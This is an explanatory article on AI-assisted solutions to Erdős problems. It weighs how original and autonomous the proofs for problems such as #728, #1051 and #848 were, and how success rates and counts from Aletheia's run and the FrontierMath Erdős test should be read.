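The two successes on #12 overlap. The problem is about infinite sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. One part asks whether such a set can keep at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to N, and another asks whether it can have nearly N. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that a yes to the second implies a yes to the first, but the agent proved them separately and the total includes both. Nobody had settled the third part, which asks whether the reciprocals of the members can add up to infinity.

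The agent solved only a variant of #138, a problem about van der Waerden numbers. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest n such that however you colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue, you always get k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9. The main problem is how fast W(k) grows, while the variant is only whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit.

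The gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) does grow, because it is always at least k. The proof starts with a red and blue colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, giving each a colour that doesn't complete an evenly spaced run of k + 1. This could fail only if k red numbers, spaced r apart, and k blue numbers, spaced b apart, both led up to the next number. Both spacings would be less than k, so the number r × b places back would belong to both runs and have to be both red and blue, which is impossible. The proof is neat but does little to settle the main question, since W(k) could have growing gaps and still grow fairly slowly.

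Even for #26, the agent solved a variant of an Erdős question that already had an answer. Erdős asked whether, for any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity, you can add a fixed amount to every member so that almost every whole number is divisible by at least one of the results. Imre Ruzsa had found a simple counterexample. Tenenbaum's variant asks only that the share of whole numbers divisible in this way can be made as close to 100% as you like. The agent built a set for which that share never exceeds about a third, which is a stronger result than Ruzsa's.

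The agent's positive answer to #741 applies to upper density, the highest level that a set's share of the first N integers keeps approaching as N grows. Bloom had suggested that Erdős probably meant upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude the problem from their group of four because the result depends on that interpretation.

The same work can be counted as nine formal statements, seven problems, five problems marked "solved", or four problems without ambiguity. It could have raised a status count like Willems's by at most five. Dividing four or seven by 353 would not give a success rate for problems, because the 353 statements include multiple parts and variants.

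The difference can grow as more systems try the same library. In October 2026, *h1* reported that another AI system had proved a different variant of #138. A count of formal statements now includes two successes for that problem, and neither answers its main question.

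## Which solutions were new, and how much was the AI's work?

When Howlett's article appeared in February 2026, published accounts credited AI with fully solving, largely on its own, seven Erdős problems that had no known earlier solution. Most of these proofs were short or stayed close to existing work. Howlett reported "at least two cases" of an original proof by AI but didn't name them. The best candidates are #728, about factorials, and #1051, about infinite sums. In other new solutions, such as the one to #848, people and a model each supplied part of the argument.

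### Joint work on #848

Problem #848 is about sets of whole numbers in which multiplying any two members, or any member by itself, and adding 1 always gives a number divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, which leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, form such a set because the result is always a multiple of 25, the square of 5. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225. This set contains 4% of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether, when N is large, any other such set can have more members among the numbers up to N.

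Part of the answer was already in the comments on Bloom's site. Van Doorn had considered multiplying a member of the set by itself. Only certain primes, such as 5, 13 and 17, have squares that can divide a² + 1, and this limits the set to about 10.5% of the numbers. Stijn Cambie had commented on how to lower that limit, and Sawhney turned his comment into a prompt asking GPT-5 Pro for a proof along those lines.

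After 21 minutes, GPT-5 Pro answered with the main new idea, that one member with an unexpected remainder restricts all the others. The remainder 18 works as well as 7, since 18² + 1 = 325 is also a multiple of 25. Suppose the set contains a number b with some other remainder. If a has remainder 7 or 18, then ab + 1 is not a multiple of 25, so it must be divisible by the square of a different prime, which happens less often and lowers the limit to about 5.5%.

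GPT-5 Pro tried to go further but made numerous errors. The finished proof first considers an even b. Then ab + 1 is odd, so it can't be a multiple of 4, and the limit drops to 3.8%. A set as large as Erdős's therefore can't contain such a b. Similar arguments rule out an odd b and any mixture of the remainders 7 and 18. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". They add that models often miss "obvious" examples that block a strategy, and overestimate existing methods.

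On the scale Tao set out in January, the solution to #848 belongs with the collaborations in which AI supplied a key step. It was a new solution to an open problem, but humans contributed too much for it to be one of Howlett's two cases.

### The factorial problem, #728

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Problem #728 asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2, and the division works because 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. The gap can be very large if a and b have no upper limit, so the intended question keeps both well below n. The solution shows that, for infinitely many n, the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log n.

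The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which makes the gap k. The condition is then that the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. In the example, m is 5 and k is 2, and 21 divides 252.

To show this, the proof compares the exponent of each prime p in the factorizations of the two numbers. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in the second number equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, when m = 5, the second number is 252. In base 3, 5 is written as 12, and adding 12 + 12 takes two carries, so 3² divides 252 but 3³ does not. The exponent of p in the first number is never more than the largest exponent of p in any one of m + 1, m + 2, ..., m + k.

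The proof needs an m that produces many carries in every relevant base, with none of the next k numbers divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. For primes above 2k, the necessary carries always occur. For smaller primes, the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail. A base-p digit of at least p/2 forces a carry, and very few values of m have too few such digits. Very few are just below a multiple of a high prime power. Even when the failures are added up over all the small primes, there are fewer of them than values in the range, so some m must work.

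According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle needed two attempts to solve the problem. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's statement of the problem was vague, and after discussion the forum's users agreed on what Erdős had probably meant. The proof covered a different version, so they regarded it as a partial result.

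On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to cover the version the forum had chosen. It produced a new argument for that version, which Aristotle turned into a Lean proof on 6 January. Alexeev had Aristotle simplify the proof the same day. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and frequent commenter on the site, then used ChatGPT to help turn the Lean code into ordinary mathematics.

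People therefore chose the problem, settled its wording, told GPT-5.2 Pro that the first version was not enough, and later searched the literature. By Barreto's account, none of them supplied a mathematical idea. But the prompting took some skill. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they therefore learned to present problems to it as easier than they were.

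Tao pointed out that Erdős had misstated the question and that people had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months. This helps to explain why nobody had already published a solution.

In 1968 Erdős set a related problem in *Elemente der Mathematik*. The published solutions show that for almost all m, the product of the integers from m + 1 to m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m, as long as k is at most a small multiple of log m. This divisibility is stronger than #728 requires, so it already gives the gap in #728 for small multiples of log n. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument gives the gap for every multiple.

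Pomerance's 2015 paper in the *American Mathematical Monthly* uses a similar method. It proves that for any fixed k, the single number m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m for almost all m, and it also relies on carries and on digits that behave as if random. When forum users asked about #728, Pomerance replied on 11 January that modifying that paper's argument should give a similar result. The modification used a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. His later note obtained slightly stronger bounds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes #728 as a minor open problem that yielded to known methods.

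### The irrational sums of #1051

Problem #1051 starts with an increasing list of whole numbers that grows very fast, such as 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. Multiply each number by the next, and add up the reciprocals of the products:

1/(2 × 4) + 1/(4 × 16) + 1/(16 × 256) + …

Erdős and Graham asked whether the total must be irrational, meaning not a fraction of whole numbers. The precise condition is that, for some c greater than 1, the nth number is eventually always more than c raised to the power 2ⁿ.

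Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, proved that the answer is yes. Its proof uses the tail of the series, which is what remains after removing all the terms that involve only the first n numbers. Suppose the total were a fraction with denominator q. Multiplying the tail by q and by the product of the first n numbers would then cancel every denominator and give a positive whole number, which must be at least 1. The tail would therefore be at least 1 divided by the product of q and those n numbers.

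If the nth number is about L raised to the power 2ⁿ, the product of the first n numbers is about L raised to the power 2 × 2ⁿ. The tail is roughly the size of its first term, 1 divided by L to the power 3 × 2ⁿ. But for large n this is far below the minimum, which is a contradiction.

The condition sets only a minimum rate of growth, so the numbers might grow unevenly. The agent dealt with this by again assuming that the total is a fraction. The product of the first n + 1 numbers could then be at most a fixed multiple of the square of the product of the first n, which forces the growth to settle to a single value of L.

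Feng and colleagues describe using the tail together with Mahler's criterion, a test for irrationality, as a classical idea. In this proof, the test comes down to the fact that a positive whole number can't be less than 1. They found earlier work on closely related questions but nothing that fully answered #1051, and the agent's argument did not seem to come directly from any earlier human one. They "tentatively believe" that this is an early example of an AI autonomously solving a "slightly non-trivial open Erdős problem of somewhat broader (mild) mathematical interest".

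Even this guarded claim is about the agent's second answer. Five mathematicians had graded the answer from the original run in December, and four accepted it. The fifth thought one important step, which the agent justified by appealing to "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses the output of another run, which the team had done for a different test. People rewrote that output for publication and corrected a small error about strict inequalities. Barreto later formalized the solution in Lean.

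Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Irrationality of Rapidly Converging Series*, then worked with the agent and Gemini Deep Think to prove a much more general theorem that includes the agent's original solution as a special case. In the original question, the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. The new theorem only requires it to grow by a factor of slightly more than 1.618, the golden ratio. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051*, a page in its library of formal statements, calls this essentially a complete answer, because some lists that grow at about that rate have a rational total.

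### The eight "autonomous" solutions

Feng and colleagues list #728 and #1051 among eight full solutions that they classify as novel and autonomous. Their own agent produced #652 and #1051. People obtained the other six using publicly available models, in most cases GPT-5.2 Pro. The table compares what published accounts report about each solution.

| Problem | Earlier solution found? | Closest earlier argument | Trouble with the wording | Known human input |
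|---|---|---|---|---|
| #205 | No | A heuristic argument by van Doorn on Bloom's site | None reported | Prompting, partly by Barreto |
| #281 | Yes | Two published theorems that together solve it differently | None reported | Prompting by Somani |
| #401 | No | Pomerance's work and the proof of #728 | None reported | Prompting, partly by Barreto |
| #543 | No | None named | None reported | Not described |
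| #652 | No | A 1998 theorem that almost immediately gives the answer | None reported | Corrections to a citation and to exponents |
| #728 | No | Pomerance's work and the solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem | Vague until the forum settled it | Prompting, choice of wording and a follow-up question |
| #729 | No | Pomerance's work and the proof of #728 | None reported | Prompting, partly by Barreto |
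| #1051 | No | Related results, but no similar argument | None reported | Choice of a second run and small corrections |

#281 doesn't belong on a list of new solutions, because of the older theorems. The team may have kept it because the AI's proof differs from the older one, which a footnote points out.

Three of the remaining seven, #728, #729 and #401, are essentially one result, though they add three to any count of solved problems. #729 concerns a divisibility between factorials similar to the one in #728, but with the small primes ignored, and #401 is a more precise version of #729. AI systems solved #729 and #401 on 10 and 11 January, and people then noticed that small changes to the proof of #728 would settle both. Sothanaphan's write-up derives all three from one general theorem.

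Barreto, a co-author of the paper who was partly responsible for four of these results, stresses there that the arguments for #205, #401, #728 and #729 closely follow earlier human ones.

The solution to #652 consists mostly of finding the right theorem. The problem concerns n points on a plane, ranked by how many different distances each has to the other points, from the lowest count to the highest. The question is whether the smallest possible value of the kth count, divided by √n, grows without limit as k increases. The agent drew circles around each of the first k points, one for each distance from that point, so every other point lies on k of these circles. A theorem that Pach and Sharir published in 1998 limits how often points and circles can meet, and the construction stays within that limit only if the kth count is large enough.

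The agent had the right logic, but it cited a 1992 theorem that the team could not find and stated it with the wrong exponents. The team replaced it with the 1998 theorem. While they were writing their paper, someone announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro that used a theorem from 2021 instead.

The remaining two are #543, which the paper lists without discussion, and #1051. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have settled any of the open questions their agent answered, "perhaps with the exception of Erdős-1051". Their results fit Tao's January description of the fully autonomous solutions, for which people had often found a very similar published result. Most of the eight show that the AI was the first to solve a problem, but not that it had an original idea.

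Feng and colleagues use "autonomous" for individual solutions, but the title of their paper calls the project "semi-autonomous". The agent wrote the arguments, and people decided which answers were correct, whether they were new, and whether they addressed what Erdős had meant.

### How nine new results became four

Google DeepMind's own count of new results had fallen from nine to five by the time the team published its paper at the end of January. The revised version of 5 February lists four, because the team reclassified #935 as a rediscovery. This explains the lower number Quanta Magazine gave in August. All the reductions came from questions about earlier literature, not mathematical errors.

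The agent answered one of the three questions in Problem #935. That question is almost the same as the one van Doorn had worked on in #367. The question is whether the product of consecutive numbers starting at n, each reduced to its repeated prime factors, can exceed any fixed multiple of n².

The agent showed that it can, using pairs of consecutive numbers such as 9,800 and 9,801. Every prime factor of each number appears more than once, so neither number shrinks. The next number, 9,802, is 2 × 13² × 29, which reduces to 169. The product of the three results is therefore more than 169 times the square of 9,800. The Pell equation gives infinitely many such pairs, and the agent proved that the number after the pair can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

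Van Doorn had posted the same construction on the page for #367 on 20 November 2025, less than three weeks before the agent finished its run. He noticed the match after the paper came out. The team checked the agent's logs and found that it had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. The team therefore called the solution an independent rediscovery. They had already described the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise.

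The four remaining results are #652, #654, #1040 and #1051, and two of them are only partial. The new result on #654 is simple. Erdős asked whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have close to n different distances to the others. The agent placed half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs around the crossing. Any point on one line is equally far from both members of each pair on the other line, so every point has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the others.

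The agent placed points at powers of 3 on one line and powers of 2 on the other, so that no four points lie on a circle. Feng and colleagues remark that such a simple example makes one wonder how carefully Erdős had thought about the question, which he himself had called perhaps too optimistic. The team's experts judged that none of the four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

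### The "at least two cases"

Howlett called the proof in each of these cases "original and valid". His article links to the Google DeepMind paper and quotes Carlo Pagano, one of its authors. The paper's summary of the agent's own results lists exactly two problems, #652 and #1051, under the heading "Autonomous Resolution", so Howlett may have meant those two.

But #652 is hard to describe as original, since its solution applies a known theorem almost directly. #728 fits Howlett's description better. By February it was the best-known example of an AI solving an Erdős problem by itself, Tao had vouched for its autonomy, and KoishiChan had searched for an earlier solution and found none. The Google DeepMind team itself singled out #1051. The solutions to #728 and #1051 also had Lean proofs, so "valid" is the easiest part of Howlett's description to confirm.

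"Original" fits #1051 better than #728. Both qualify if the word means only that nobody had published the answer, but #728 probably doesn't if it requires a new method, because Pomerance could reach a similar result by adapting the 2015 paper. "At least two" is cautious wording that remains correct if any of the other candidates also qualify.

### Later solutions of greater weight

The solution to #1196 in the spring of 2026 used an idea that specialists had missed. The problem dates from 1966 and concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. It asks for a limit on the same kind of sum as in #164, for sets whose members are all large. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, world-class mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it. Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, got the solution from a single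 prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro.

The solution uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Such a process can move repeatedly from a number to one of its divisors. Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can include at most one member of a primitive set, which limits the set's size. heise's *Creative solution* reports Tao's view that the proof revealed a closer connection between Markov processes and the structure of whole numbers than the literature had made explicit. In May, eight people, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, published a paper that developed the method and used it to prove another conjecture from 1966, #1217.

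Price wrote a single prompt, which was less input than Barreto gave for #728, where GPT-5.2 Pro needed a corrected question and a second request. But Price couldn't check the answer and relied on Barreto to find mathematicians who would check it. People also did much of the work of turning the model's output into a general method.

The unit distance problem, #90, was even more important. The OpenAI model that found a counterexample in May used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, where Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier proof by an AI had "come close to that". Mathematicians substantially improved the result within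 weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

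## How many attempts failed?

Nobody knows how many attempts on the Erdős problems failed, because people rarely report failed attempts with AI tools. The few groups that counted their failures failed far more often than they succeeded. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, worked on 700 problems listed as open and correctly answered 13 as Erdős had intended them. Most of those 13 already had published solutions. In September 2026 the best of five AI models solved 2 of 68 harder problems in a test with a fixed budget.

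A list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed, so it can't be used alone to calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A hundred solutions would be impressive if people had made 200 attempts, but much less so if they had made 20,000. There can be more attempts than problems on Bloom's list, because anyone can put the same problem to several models, or to one model repeatedly.

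### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia tried every problem that the database marked "open" in early December. Its verifier reads each proposed answer in ordinary language and judges whether it might be correct. The verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers.

Mathematicians on the team, most of them not experts in the relevant field, then graded those 212. Feng and colleagues write that they prioritized speed, and that this may have made the judgements noisier. A smaller group of experts reviewed the 27 remaining candidates and asked outside specialists about any answer that was correct but might not be new.

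The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws, 50 were correct but did not address the intended question, and 13 answered the intended question correctly. The last two rows of the table use the team's revised classification of February 2026.

| Answers | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
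|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the agent's own check | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 19.6% | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, including partial results | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

For someone who has to read the answers that the agent approves, the relevant figure is 6.5%, or about one useful answer in 15. For someone who picks a problem from the list and hopes for a useful answer, it is 1.9%. The 31.5% figure is also accurate, but it makes the agent look the most successful.

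More than two-thirds of the graded answers were wrong, even though the agent's own verifier had passed them. Nobody graded the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so some of them may be correct.

Nine of the 13 problems turned out to have earlier solutions, and two of the other four results were partial, so the 1.9% is not a rate of new solutions. The 700 problems are also an unreliable base for such a rate, because the "open" label doesn't show how many of them could have yielded a new solution.

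These rates are for one system in one week. The 13 successes don't include #728, #729 or #401, which other AI systems had solved by 11 January. Aletheia's failure on a problem in December was therefore weak evidence about whether another model could solve it a month later.

Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice to emphasise their failures. They call the usual evidence that AI is "accelerating science" one-sided because it includes the tasks that an AI finished faster than a person would have, but not the hours people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier sources. In their own project, people graded more than 14 unusable answers for each usable one.

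### A public record of attempts

The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, that records failed attempts as well as successful ones. It covers Erdős problems and questions from MathOverflow, and most of the attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. Anyone can contribute attempts, but only ones made with models among the most advanced at the time, such as Gemini Deep Think and Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

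The site has nine review labels. "Unreviewed" and "flagged" mean that nobody has reviewed the attempt yet. "Incorrect", "partial", "plausible" and "accepted" describe how good the argument is, and an "accepted" answer needs a citation. The other three are for answers that are right in some sense but add little. A "technicality" fits the wording but misses the intended problem, a "trivial" answer follows immediately from standard results, and a "known" answer reproduces an earlier result.

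The site's "solved" status means only that the model's output contains a claimed solution, so a count of "solved" entries would measure how often models produce claimed solutions, correct or not.

In January 2026 The Decoder reported a success rate of one to two percent in the record, or one success per 50 to 100 attempts, with the successes clustered around easier problems. The Decoder doesn't explain which labels counted as successes or how many attempts the estimate covers. The estimate is close to Google DeepMind's 1.9%, but that figure includes solutions the agent had looked up, so the match may be a coincidence. Contributors also choose what to submit, and some failures are probably still missing.

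The estimate describes the results people got with models from late 2025. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

### What a controlled test can fix

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) writes that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. People often leave out their failures and don't disclose how many attempts a result took or how much computing it used. It can also be unclear how much a mathematician guided the model and how much of the answer was already published.

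Adamczewski and Bloom point out a fifth difficulty, which is that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems. This makes it hard to tell when AI first became able to solve them.

A test with a fixed list of problems can deal with most of this. The organisers choose the problems in advance, publish the budget, and report every result, including failures. Every model tries the same problems under the same conditions, without human help. But a model could still remember a published proof, so the organisers also need problems with no published solution.

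First Proof takes its questions from mathematicians' unpublished work. In the third round, in October 2026, five systems each had 24 hours to answer ten questions, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888.

Open problems are the alternative. A problem that many specialists have studied is less likely to have a forgotten solution, but solving even a famous problem may take only a small change to a known method.

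### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom and Epoch AI took this second approach in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He chose problems whose solutions would each be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced them. He also tried to avoid problems where solving one would immediately solve another.

Problem #508 is the one deliberate exception. It asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the test has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 6, for example, would settle three of the 68 conjectures.

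A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Using Lean makes the results reliable but also makes the test harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, where the AI's proof was 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

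Epoch AI published the first scores on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Newer models may have done better.

One of the two was #126, which concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding pairs from a set of n whole numbers. GPT-6 Astra proved that, whichever numbers are chosen, this count must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log n as n grows. The proof took 16 hours and cost $247.

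The other was #74, about infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable. In such a graph, any piece with n points needs only two colours once a few lines are removed, and the number of lines removed may grow very slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slow this growth, some such graph would still need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra showed that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

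The score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the test software calculated its costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, some attempts cost more than $540 at the true price. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this and left out a disproof of #1 that was over budget at $405. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three of 68, or 4%.

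They also made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 at least once, adding #1, #548 and #571. This cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The model solved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four, but #548 and #571 in only one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, all failed.

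By 29 October, the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's test listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved. That count includes solutions from the official run, the extra attempts and anyone else, with or without AI, and there was no common budget, so the 25% is not a score. Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's large release of 6 October, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model.

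Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given that model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 problems, or about 9%. That figure includes partial progress and problems from all over mathematics, so it is not a success rate for Erdős problems.

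### Forgotten problems and famous ones

A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the problems are. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten questions in First Proof but solved two of Bloom's 68, where it had a much larger budget for each problem. Part of the gap is due to Bloom's problems requiring proofs in Lean, while First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs. But the First Proof questions had short solutions that someone had already found, while specialists had failed for decades to solve many of Bloom's.

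For the same reason, the 3% can't be compared directly with Aletheia's 1.9% from December. Aletheia tried all the open problems, including forgotten ones with easy answers. By August, people had spent months trying AI on the list, and many of the easy problems had been solved. Bloom then chose the hardest and most interesting tenth of what was left. A similar percentage on those problems is a much greater achievement.

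Bloom had earlier criticised using his whole list to measure AI progress, partly because the problems are uneven. He contrasts the forgotten problems that AI solved with #90, #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers and partial results. In *FrontierMath Erdős* he calls the AI solutions to these three a "watershed moment".

Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which different choices of members always have different sums. The question is whether the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the example the fraction is a half, and mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small as you like. In a count of status changes, this result has the same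 weight as #397, the olympiad problem.

Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of the same calibre as the 68 by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. In Willems's record, 157 problems changed to a resolved label between October 2025 and the end of August 2026. By Bloom's estimate, then, AI solutions to problems of that calibre made up at most about 3% of those changes.

Even the small solutions can show a useful ability. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", but nobody had solved them before, or at least nobody had connected a solution with Erdős's question. Experts have limited time, while an AI agent can go through 700 neglected problems in about a week. The team sees this as a way to speed up work on such problems, provided that the tools become more reliable.

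Reliability matters because checking proofs takes up experts' time. In August 2026 Tao wrote that sites such as Bloom's already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert had yet volunteered to check a substantial number of them.
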